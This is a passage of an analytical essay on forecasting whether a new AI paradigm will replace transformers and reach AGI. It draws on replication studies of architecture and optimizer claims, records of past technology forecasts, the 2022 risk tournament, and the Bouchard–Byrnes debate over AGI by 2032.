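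Poor reimplementation does not seem to explain the failures. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant, the Universal Transformer. Two did better than the first attempt, but none matched the standard model.

The 51 variants are now old enough to show which ones the field adopted. By a rough count, four are standard in leading open models: SwiGLU (one of the gated functions), a simpler normalization called RMS norm, and two versions of mixture of experts. All four were among the 15 that passed, and the other 11 came from the 47 variants that did not become standard. Laplace's rule gives a pass rate of 5/6 for the first group and 12/49 for the second, a likelihood ratio of 3.4. Passing would raise a 2 percent estimate to 6.5 percent, and failing would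 lower it to less than half a percent.

This supports a ratio of about 3 for a small-scale win, but only when someone else ran the test. Four winners is also a very small sample, and the ratio would have been 2.7 if one of them had failed. Mixture of experts had an advantage because its inventors had developed it in the same codebase that the re-test used. All of these are changes to the transformer, so a design that replaces it might behave differently.

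Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications, using models of 1.2 billion parameters scored on 12 benchmarks. Six appeared to help. But if none of the 19 had an effect and each test had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 62 percent. They therefore applied a stricter threshold, dividing the 5 percent by 19, and two modifications passed. One of the two, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. That leaves one of the 19, a change to attention called Softpick, which had raised average accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in the smaller model.

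One in 19 may be too low a count. Seven promising modifications, including Softpick, completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the standard model. Their average gain was 1.2 points, up from 0.5 in the smaller model. The modifications may help more in larger models, or the standard model may have had an unlucky run. All seven comparisons used the same single run of the standard model, so an unlucky one would have inflated every gain. The run would have to be very unlucky to explain the whole gain, but the seven results are still much weaker evidence than seven independent ones.

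The choice of measure matters too, especially for replacements for attention. For example, a model with sigmoid attention had a loss only 2.4 percent worse than the standard model's, but its accuracy on the benchmarks was 16 points lower. Nearly matching a transformer on loss is therefore weak evidence that a new design can do the same tasks.

Small-scale failures are not conclusive either. Zhao and colleagues found that HyperConnections, which adds extra links between layers, made the 1.2-billion-parameter model worse, although its inventors had reported gains in a far larger one. But Zhao and colleagues had left out part of the original design because their shared code could not support it.

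### Re-tests of optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its parameters. Most LLM developers have long used one called AdamW, while the inventors of rival optimizers have often claimed that theirs train models up to twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rivals on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer separately.

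Researchers had claimed a twofold speed-up for four of the ten optimizers (Sophia, Muon, MARS and Cautious AdamW). But the best speed-up for any optimizer was 1.4 times, on the smallest models, and it shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. SOAP came closest to its claimed speed-up, which was 1.4 times over a properly tuned AdamW.

Much of the exaggeration came from comparing new optimizers with a poorly tuned AdamW. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, so a researcher who used the original recipe could find a twofold gain for an optimizer that was no better than well-tuned AdamW. Wen and colleagues list five papers that used the original recipe. Because results from separate teams can share a flaw, a forecaster should check what the teams compared their methods with before treating their results as independent.

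Re-tests can also disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared 11 methods by training about 2,900 models. It found that two others, AdEMAMix and MARS, did best in the largest standard models, which had 720 million parameters. Several methods beat AdamW in short runs, but AdamW narrowed the gap with some of them in longer ones. Wen and colleagues think the rankings differ largely because the models processed different amounts of text between adjustments.

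A third group, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), argued in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that re-tests can be unfair to new optimizers. The best settings change as models grow, and tuning large models thoroughly takes too much computation to be practical. The group worked out rules for adjusting the settings with model size. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. Small errors in the settings matter because loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a 2 percent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 percent difference in computation.

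Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. So Muon has had success even though the claim that it doubles training speed failed when re-tested. A forecaster who judged Muon only by that claim would have dismissed it too early.

### Predicting which idea will win

Running these tests is expensive, so it would be useful if experts could predict which ideas will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can, using pairs of ideas from conference papers. The study recruited 25 researchers in language processing and assigned five to each of 45 pairs. They read descriptions of two methods with the same goal and judged which one did better on most of the benchmarks. The majority was right 48.9 percent of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Even the best expert on each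 topic, chosen after seeing the answers, raised this only to 60 percent.

A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 older pairs and could look up earlier papers did better, scoring 64.4 percent on the same 45 pairs and 77 percent on the full set of 1,585. Ordinary versions of leading models scored close to 50 percent, under a rule that also counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the order of the two ideas was reversed.

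If the two ideas are equally likely to win beforehand, the verdict of a judge with accuracy a has a likelihood ratio of a/(1 − a). The ratio is 3.3 for an accuracy of 77 percent, 1.8 for 64.4 percent and just under 1 for the experts, so the experts' vote should hardly change the estimate. With only 45 pairs, though, the 95 percent interval for the experts' accuracy runs from about 35 to 63 percent, so their ratio could be as high as 1.7.

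The 77 percent has a different weakness, because the right answer was whichever idea did better in the published paper, and the re-tests show how unreliable such comparisons can be. The system may partly have learned which ideas tend to be reported as better. Wen, Si and colleagues also tested it on unpublished ideas that researchers had implemented for another study, where it scored 63.6 percent. The corresponding ratio of about 1.7 is a safer guide to how much weight to give its predictions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on leaderboard results could match or beat leading general models at the same kind of task, but did not establish how well their rankings would help researchers choose projects.

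Forecasting whether an advance will happen at all seems to be harder than comparing two ideas. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models, all since surpassed by newer ones, on questions built from 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 49.1 percent of yes-or-no questions about whether a result would appear by a certain date, while answering "no" to all of them would have scored 57 percent. The models also predicted advances too late, by averages ranging from five months to three years.

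One of GPT-5.4's mistakes shows how a base rate can mislead. The model was asked whether researchers would demonstrate a particular effect of opioid drugs in mice by December 2025, and it answered no because such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by then. But the questions came from real findings and altered versions of them, so the correct answer was "yes" about 43 percent of the time, however narrow the claim. The model's reasoning would have been sensible for a claim somebody had made up.

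The same model did much better at choosing which of four methods would produce an advance. It chose correctly 79 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When it had to propose a method itself, its answers scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what researchers did. A forecaster of AI paradigms usually faces the second task, because nobody can supply a short list that is sure to include the paradigm that succeeds.

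### Brumby-14B

In October 2025, Manifest AI released Brumby-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters and no attention layers. It uses power retention, which carries a running state of fixed size, as a state space model does. Manifest AI built it by replacing the attention layers in an existing transformer, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and retraining the result, at a stated cost of $4,000.

This shows that developers can cheaply remove attention from a fairly large trained model and still have a usable one. But the $4,000 leaves out the much larger cost of training Qwen3-14B, so the result doesn't show that they could have built the model without attention for anything near that amount. Brumby inherited most of its knowledge from a network that had learned it with attention. We don't yet know whether power retention can learn as well from scratch, or whether it would match attention in models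 a hundred times larger.

The model's inherited ability also limits how far the result should move the estimate. If power retention is eventually going to replace attention, a conversion like this should work with a probability of, say, 90 percent. But it could easily work even if power retention never replaces attention, because the model already had so much of its ability before the conversion. If the probability in that case is 45 percent, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a 2 percent estimate rises to 3.9 percent.

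A model without attention is most likely to fall short at recall over long texts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compared transformers with linear models, which carry a running state, at sizes up to 8 billion parameters. The transformers were better at recalling information from their input at every size, and the results suggest that models need attention for recall beyond a few hundred tokens. A popular test that hides a fact in a text would have missed this difference, because all 24 model configurations scored at least 99.4 percent on it at 500 tokens. Passing a test that every design passes has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the estimate.

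Part of the weakness may come from training. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found that the number of facts linear attention models could retrieve grew roughly in proportion to the size of their running state, but that ordinary training did not reliably develop this ability. After extra training on copying, a linear model could reproduce long passages accurately. These findings may not apply to power retention, which updates its state differently, but they are a reason not to treat poor recall as proof that the approach cannot work.

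Outsiders have used Brumby since its release. For example, audreyt's *Brumby 14B Base GGUF* converts the model to a format that runs on ordinary computers. This is not a replication, because it reuses Manifest AI's trained parameters. Thirteen months after the release, there is no public sign that an outside group has trained a large model from scratch with power retention. If 30 percent of paradigms that eventually succeed and 3 percent of those that fail would have had such a replication by now, the likelihood ratio for its absence is 0.70/0.97 = 0.72, and the estimate falls from 3.9 to 2.9 percent.

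Developers of larger models have mostly chosen to keep some attention. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super mixes transformer layers with Mamba-2 layers (*Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*), and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B has 48 linear-attention layers and 16 full-attention layers (*Fewer Bits, More Tries*, 2026). The spread of such hybrids makes it more likely that power retention will become one component of a larger system, but less likely that it will replace attention altogether.

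## How accurate technology forecasters have been

Estimates like the one for power retention rely on guessed probabilities. How much to trust those guesses depends partly on how accurate past technology forecasts have been. Researchers have measured success rates from 14 percent to more than 76 percent. The rates vary largely because researchers defined success differently.

### Whether and when

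The low figure comes from Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted year was off by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's horizon. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. About 38 percent of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer ones.

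Lindy's law gives a baseline. Suppose a forecaster knows only that something has not happened for N years, and predicts that it will happen N years from now. By the continuous rule, their chance of a hit is 1.3/2.3 − 0.7/1.7, or 15 percent. The long-range forecasters dated events about as accurately as this forecaster would, and the short-range forecasters did much better.

Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods worked best for predicting when an event would happen, while asking experts worked best for predicting whether it would happen. Forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late, so adding a few years to every date would not have helped.

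The high figure comes from *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), which put the accuracy of military technology forecasts at 76 percent or better, depending on the definition. Their earlier study, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), assessed 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the predictions and gave partial credit to those that were half right. A prediction counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any country had tested and qualified a complete system, offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally.

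Under this definition, a technology can't arrive too early. If someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would arrive in 2020, and an army fielded it in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a hit, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a miss because their window would not have opened until late 2012. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' hedges, so "possible, if research goes well" became a definite prediction. A forecaster who thought a technology had a 40 percent chance of appearing got full credit if it appeared and none if it didn't.

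For AI, the 76 percent accuracy figure applies at most to the first steps in the chain from "it works" to AGI. One of the 81 predictions, for example, was that tank munitions would be laser-guided, which can come true without laser guidance replacing any other technology. Nobody has a comparable record for predictions that one approach will replace another.

Forecasts about computing have been unusually accurate. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Richard Albright reviewed 100 predictions that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communication were right, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field. Albright asks whether steady trends such as Moore's law made computing more predictable. If they did, the 80 percent is encouraging for forecasts of the size of training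 runs in 2035, but much less so for forecasts of a new paradigm, which has no such trend to extrapolate.

### Records that are hard to score

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for better evidence and found little. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) describes his search for large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He also paid the Fye study's team for a follow-up on long-range forecasts, but that was difficult to learn from too.

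Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "menial robot services" to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a program that scores well on IQ tests but can do nothing else would count. Another predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check, as with a 1980 prediction that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, because the available sources had no figure for that year.

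Evaluators may learn little about forecasters' skill even from forecasts they can score. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so those who were right half the time could have been well calibrated or wildly overconfident. Evaluators also usually lack a simple forecasting method to compare them with. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random-guess comparison that Fye and colleagues used, and the comparison with Lindy's law above is rough because it assumes that a typical forecaster picked the median date. Few forecasters expected anyone to check their forecasts, so they had little incentive to be accurate.

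### Borders and bombs over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking for probabilities on precise questions. His project asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change or regions secede. After the last 25-year period ended in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

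Experts on nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. They also beat a baseline that gave every country the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Expertise made no difference on borders, where experts scored 0.097 and the others 0.092. Errors also grew two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast on borders as on proliferation.

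Tetlock and colleagues chose variables that change slowly, with between 5 and 25 percent of cases changing over 25 years. The probabilities for AI paradigms fall outside this range. At one change every 18.5 years, the chance of at least one new era in 25 years is 74 percent, while the chance that a particular named approach will take over is around 2 percent. The forecasters also worked from a list of countries, whereas the next paradigm may be something nobody has named. The proliferation result shows that specialists can sometimes forecast accurately 25 years ahead, but expertise does not guarantee this, as the borders result shows.

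One of the forecasters' habits, raising their estimates too slowly as the period got longer, probably does carry over to technology. Someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance in five years, and thinks the risk is constant, should give it 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, over 25 years. Uncertainty about the rate justifies a somewhat lower figure, such as the 36 percent that the continuous rule gives, but not one near 10 percent.

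### Events that forecasters called impossible

The best-known figure on extreme forecasts comes from Tetlock's 2005 study of expert political judgement, in which about 15 percent of the events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened. If the same were true of AI experts, a forecast of 0.1 percent would be too low by a factor of 150. But political events that somebody thinks worth asking about are not typical, and most proposed AI approaches would fail even if every expert were badly overconfident.

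The long-range study is less alarming. Its forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round anything below 5 percent down to zero, so a zero could mean 4 percent. As a result, 65 percent of answers were zero. The event happened in 393, or 7 percent, of the 5,807 forecasts below 50 percent. The rate ranged from 2 percent for proliferation experts to 10 percent for non-experts on borders. These figures include answers as high as 40 percent, so events given a zero probably happened less often.

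The ranking of forecasters can also depend on whether a single rare event happens. On average, the proliferation experts gave nuclear war a 5 percent chance within ten years, and the others gave it 13 percent. There was no nuclear war, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out, the experts would have done worse on both scores, with a log penalty of 3.21 compared with 2.63 for the others.

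Forecasting platforms have far more questions, but their average scores are almost no help in judging how accurate their small probabilities are. Metaculus reported a Brier score of 0.207 on its yes-or-no questions about AI, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get the same score by answering either 29 or 71 percent to every question. If a platform's 2 percent forecasts came true 6 percent of the time, the error would add only (0.06 − 0.02)², or 0.0016, to its Brier score on those questions. Checking small probabilities therefore requires counting the outcomes of those forecasts separately. By the Rule of Three, it takes about 300 questions with no events to rule out a true rate of 1 percent. The questions would also have to be fairly independent, and AI questions often aren't.

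### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how several low probabilities can fail together. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

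These are the average probabilities they had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
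| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four outcomes, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to 1 in 500. On any one row of the table, the likelihood ratio in the experts' favor is between 2 and 4.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost far less than it did. Adjusting every forecast on the assumption that experts are too cautious would have improved their AI forecasts and made their climate forecasts worse.

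Individual superforecasters and experts also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or numbers that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

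Over short periods, people who follow AI closely can do better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared benchmark results with forecasts made about a year ahead. These forecasters also had a trend to extrapolate. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best result was 40.7 percent. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where the forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82 percent.

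One of the tournament's most extreme AI forecasts is still unresolved. Superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' record on the Olympiad is a reason to doubt their 1 percent, but the tournament showed no clear link between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risks, so there is no simple way to tell from the first 38 questions which group to believe about the rest.

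### Brooks's "next big thing"

Rodney Brooks made a prediction that is much closer to the subject of paradigms. On 1 January 2018, he published a table of dated forecasts and promised to review it every year until 2050. He predicted that the "generally agreed upon 'next big thing' in AI beyond deep learning" would emerge by 2027, but no earlier than 2023. He added that it would be something "someone is already working on, and there are already published papers about it".

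Brooks (2024) judged that his prediction about the "next big thing" in AI was correct. He said it was LLMs, which had arrived in 2023, and that the key paper was the 2017 transformer paper. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) also judged the prediction correct. Brooks attributed his success to having noticed how long earlier big ideas in AI had taken, so he was essentially using a base rate.

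Brooks did not foresee that LLMs would be the next big thing in AI. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) answers "No and yes" to whether he saw them coming, and admits that he was lucky with the date. At the start of 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release, he still thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. If someone with more than forty years in the field could not identify the successful idea even then, it is hard to see how anyone could have done so reliably in 2018.

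Brooks's date deserves some credit. If a new era begins every 18.5 years on average, the chance that the next one would begin between 2023 and 2027 was 18 percent. Lindy's law, counting from AlexNet, gives 17 percent. A correct prediction at these probabilities can raise the odds that his method works by a factor of six at most. His claim about existing papers was safer, since ideas usually take years to catch on, though the transformer paper was only about six months old when he made it.

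The phrase "beyond deep learning" is the bigger problem, because LLMs are deep neural networks and so, read literally, can't be beyond it. In other rows of the table, Brooks predicted growing talk of deep learning's limits and press stories that its era was over, which suggests that he expected something more different from deep learning than LLMs are. On that reading the prediction has not come true, though its deadline is the end of 2027. Brooks now writes that the recent successes still rest on a kind of artificial neuron developed by 1960, and he predicts that by 2036 the search for something well beyond it will have produced no clear winner.

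The start date is also debatable. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month before the window opened, but Brooks reasonably counted the year it became a big thing. A judge who dated the change to GPT-3 in 2020 would have marked him wrong for predicting it too late. Brooks scored himself openly and kept the original wording, which is more than most forecasters do, but someone else could score the same prediction as a hit, a miss or unresolved.

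### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on some kinds of question. The main comparison is ForecastBench, a continuing test that Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced to measure how accurately AI systems predict future events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. The institute had extrapolated that parity would come in November.

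Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers. Good Judgment also pointed out that an earlier model's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it was shown. This objection is serious because copying a good price produces a good score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August. None clearly beat the market prices after allowing for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

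Metaculus ran a more recent comparison in the first months of 2026. On 99 questions, a team of the best bots scored 1.25 points below a team of ten professional forecasters, with a 95 percent interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had trailed by 20 points. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, so the evidence supports rough parity only between teams. Good Judgment's complaint that ForecastBench used stale human forecasts does not apply to the Metaculus comparison.

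Whether AI will become far more accurate than human forecasters is less clear. Scott Alexander puts the chance at about 70 percent in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* He suggests that long-run questions about AI may be unusually predictable for a sufficiently intelligent forecaster, who could work out whether current methods will keep improving. Sports are harder to predict because leagues work hard to keep the outcome uncertain. The success of AI paradigms may be predictable over the long run, but today's scores can't confirm it because all of the questions in the Metaculus tournament resolved within months. The tournament's standard bots were also told to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

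That is good advice for a question about next quarter's car sales, and it would almost always look right on a three-month question about new paradigms. If the chance of a new paradigm is 4.8 percent a year, it is about 1.2 percent in three months, so asking a new three-month question every quarter would produce about one "yes" in 21 years. A forecaster who always answered zero would score on average only 0.00014 Brier points per question worse than one who gave the correct probability. The superforecasters' former lead over AI on ForecastBench was 0.017, more than a hundred times as large.

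## A dispute over AGI within seven years from a new paradigm

People have to judge a seven-year forecast mainly by the reasons behind it, because questions that resolve within months cannot settle it. In October 2025, Yarrow Bouchard and Steven Byrnes argued over such a forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025), Bouchard put the chance of AGI within seven years at "significantly less than" 0.1 percent, and was at least 95 percent confident in that judgement. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who describes his focus as brain algorithms, replied the next day. Neither expected LLMs to become AGI, so they were arguing about whatever comes after LLMs.

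### Separating the claims

Bouchard called two things extremely unlikely. The first was AGI by 2032 by any route, and the 0.1 percent figure applies to this claim. The second, at the end of the post, was that the paradigm that eventually improves on LLMs would go from conception to a working AGI within seven years, even if somebody discovered it soon. Bouchard gave no number for this conditional claim.

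Byrnes objected only to the conditional claim. He first took it to mean a probability below 10 percent, and later below 0.1 percent, and thought a sensible starting point was "50-50". If Bouchard had said "below 20 percent", Byrnes would not have bothered to reply. Bouchard answered that they had never given a number for that claim, but agreed that Byrnes's reading was understandable because they had used the same phrase for both claims.

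The 50-50 was meant for someone who knows only that some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more, and it was not Byrnes's own forecast either. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), an essay from that June, he expects the next paradigm to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, but he thinks superintelligence is "probably" 5 to 25 years away. If "probably" means 80 percent, spread evenly over those 20 years, about 10 percent falls before the end of 2032, plus a little for an arrival within five years. That is more than a hundred times Bouchard's figure, though Byrnes also thinks AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2032.

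### When the clock starts

Each side supported its view with historical comparisons:

| Comparison | Used by | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early LLM papers to passing PhD-level exams | Byrnes | 2018–2025 | 7 |
| Backpropagation to AlexNet | Bouchard | 1970–2011 | 41 |
| First model neurons to AlphaGo's win at Go | Bouchard | 1943–2016 | 73 |
| Yann LeCun's research plan to human-level AI | Bouchard | 2022–2034 or later | 12 or more (forecast) |
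| Richard Sutton's research plan to understanding intelligence | Bouchard | 2022–2030 | 8 (forecast, 25% chance) |
| Wilbur Wright's guess about flight to the first flight | Byrnes | 1901–1903 | 2 (Wright guessed 50) |

Byrnes argued that an accurate prediction of AI's next seven years would have sounded absurd in 2018. In his account, an approach that consisted of a paper or two grew to have 40,000 papers and hundreds of billions of dollars behind it. Over the same period, AI went from being unable to pass an eighth-grade science test to passing PhD qualifying exams in every field.

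Bouchard replied that LLMs were still not AGI when the seven years were up. Most people who thought LLMs would become AGI expected it to take another two to seven years, for a total of 9 to 14. The example therefore shows that AI can improve enormously in seven years, which Bouchard already accepted, but it doesn't show that AI can reach AGI in that time.

Bouchard's 41 years have a different problem, which is that they cover the stage of an idea's development before the one covered by Byrnes's seven years, so the two figures do not conflict. The 41 years run from an early version of backpropagation to its decisive success (42 years, if AlexNet is dated to its win in 2012). The seven years cover what happened after an approach had started to work. LLMs were also slow when counted from the first paper, since researchers had published neural language models by 2003. Flight came two years after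 Wright's guess, but 104 years after George Cayley's 1799 design for a fixed-wing aircraft.

Byrnes eventually drew this distinction himself. He agreed that getting from an approach's first obscure paper to superintelligence takes far longer than seven years. He disputed only that it takes that long from the last obscure paper, after which the results are too impressive to ignore. Byrnes thus conceded Bouchard's claim as literally stated, since it was about the time from conception. But the claim is then much less useful for predicting AGI by 2032, because the right idea may already be old. Byrnes suggested that somebody might have discovered it ten or more years ago. Bouchard replied, "Yeah, maybe. Who knows?" That is a fair answer, but anyone who gives it cannot rule out AGI by 2032 on the grounds that new ideas take decades.

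None of the comparisons ends in AGI, so there is no completed case of what both sides wanted to predict. The completed cases also suffer from survivorship bias, because an approach that never succeeds has no end date to measure.

The forecasts in the table are weak evidence too. Bouchard treated LeCun's and Sutton's dates as goals, and noted that both men had warned people not to rely on them. Bouchard argued that the true times are probably longer, since researchers tend to be optimistic about their own plans. Bouchard also listed predictions that had proved too optimistic, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would replace radiologists by 2021. Byrnes replied that someone in 1900 could have made a similar list of failed predictions about aeroplanes, and would have been wrong about the Wright brothers three years later. But Wright's pessimistic guess about flight is memorable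 because it was so far off, and one example isn't enough to tell whether inventors usually guess too early or too late. Together the examples support a wide range of dates.

The two also disagreed about whether the next paradigm would develop faster than LLMs had. Byrnes thought it would, because researchers now have far more computing power, better software and many experts in running large systems. The commenter titotal objected that people had built much of this for the current approach. Byrnes answered that some of it would carry over, as general tools for distributed computing had helped deep learning. Bouchard accepted this for general tools but doubted it for software designed for deep learning.

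Computing power could matter more than software. Bouchard argued that few researchers could test new ideas if AGI needed as much computation as a brain, and mentioned a pessimistic estimate that matching a brain would take at least 300 times the electricity the United States uses. Byrnes expects a single gaming graphics card to be enough, even for training. These estimates differ too much to justify confidence in either a fast or a slow transition. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* also argued that weaker, less efficient versions of a new paradigm should come first and run on large clusters, and noted that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill. If so, the transition would be slower than Byrnes expects, though it could still take less than seven years.

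### Being 95 percent sure of a probability below 0.1 percent

Bouchard's confidence in the 0.1 percent figure creates a problem that has nothing to do with history. Someone who is 95 percent sure that a chance is below 0.1 percent gives 5 percent to its being higher. Suppose that in that case the chance is 10 percent. Even if the chance is zero in the other 95 percent of cases,

P(AGI by 2032) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10% = 0.5 percent

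This is five times the stated limit. The reasoning is the same as for a possible flaw in an argument, except that the forecaster has supplied the chance of being wrong. To stay below 0.1 percent, Bouchard would have to be more than 99 percent sure, or believe that the chance averages less than 2 percent when they are wrong.

An average below 2 percent is possible, but hard to defend when informed people give much higher figures. In a follow-up post that November, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) noted that AI experts and superforecasters put the median date for AGI after 2045, and thought this made the forecast look less extreme. But a late median is compatible with a substantial chance of early arrival. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI by 2030 a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. These figures are at least 10 and 90 times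 Bouchard's, for a date two years earlier.

In the same post, Bouchard suggested that the true figure might be below one in 10,000, and that the stated one was higher only because Bouchard wanted to move towards other people's forecasts. Bouchard considers such deference a bad habit, and distrusts people who forecast AGI soon because many of them seem not to know that most experts disagree. But the 0.5 percent follows from Bouchard's own 5 percent and a guess about what would be true if Bouchard were wrong, so it does not depend on other people's forecasts. With the same guess of 10 percent, a figure below one in 10,000 would require more than 99.9 percent confidence.

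Bouchard was so confident partly because every account of how LLMs could reach AGI by 2032 seemed to contain an impossible step or a contradiction. If those criticisms are right, they rule out only the routes that people have described, and a new paradigm would probably be a route that nobody has described.

### An explicit estimate

An explicit estimate shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose the question is whether a new paradigm will produce AGI within the next seven years, with the clock starting when the paradigm stops being obscure. Three things have to happen:

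P(AGI from a new paradigm) = P(it breaks through in time) × P(it can lead to AGI) × P(it gets there before the deadline)

The record of past eras gave a 28 percent chance of a new breakthrough within seven years. None of the approaches behind the four changes of era since 1956 has produced AGI, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/6, or 17 percent, chance that the next approach can produce it. This estimate is rough, because deep learning and the transformer might still lead to AGI.

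The last factor can start from Byrnes's 50-50. However, that is the chance of finishing within a full seven years, and a paradigm that breaks through in the fifth year has only two left. If the breakthrough is equally likely at any point in the period, and the yearly chance of reaching AGI afterwards is constant, the average chance of finishing in time is

1 − 0.5/ln 2 = 28 percent

The estimate is therefore 0.28 × 0.17 × 0.28, or 1.3 percent. The same method gives 1.0 percent for the original deadline at the end of 2032, which is now six years away.

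The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values:

| Input | Low | Central | High | Estimate with the low value | Estimate with the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks through within seven years | 11% | 28% | 44% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Can lead to AGI | 2% | 17% | 60% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| Gets there before the deadline | 8% | 28% | 86% | 0.4% | 4.1% |

The values for the breakthrough come from the earlier calculations with a first-trial probability of 1/50 and with Lindy's law. The 8 percent for speed assumes even odds of reaching AGI within 30 years of the breakthrough, and the 86 percent assumes Byrnes's delay of zero to two years.

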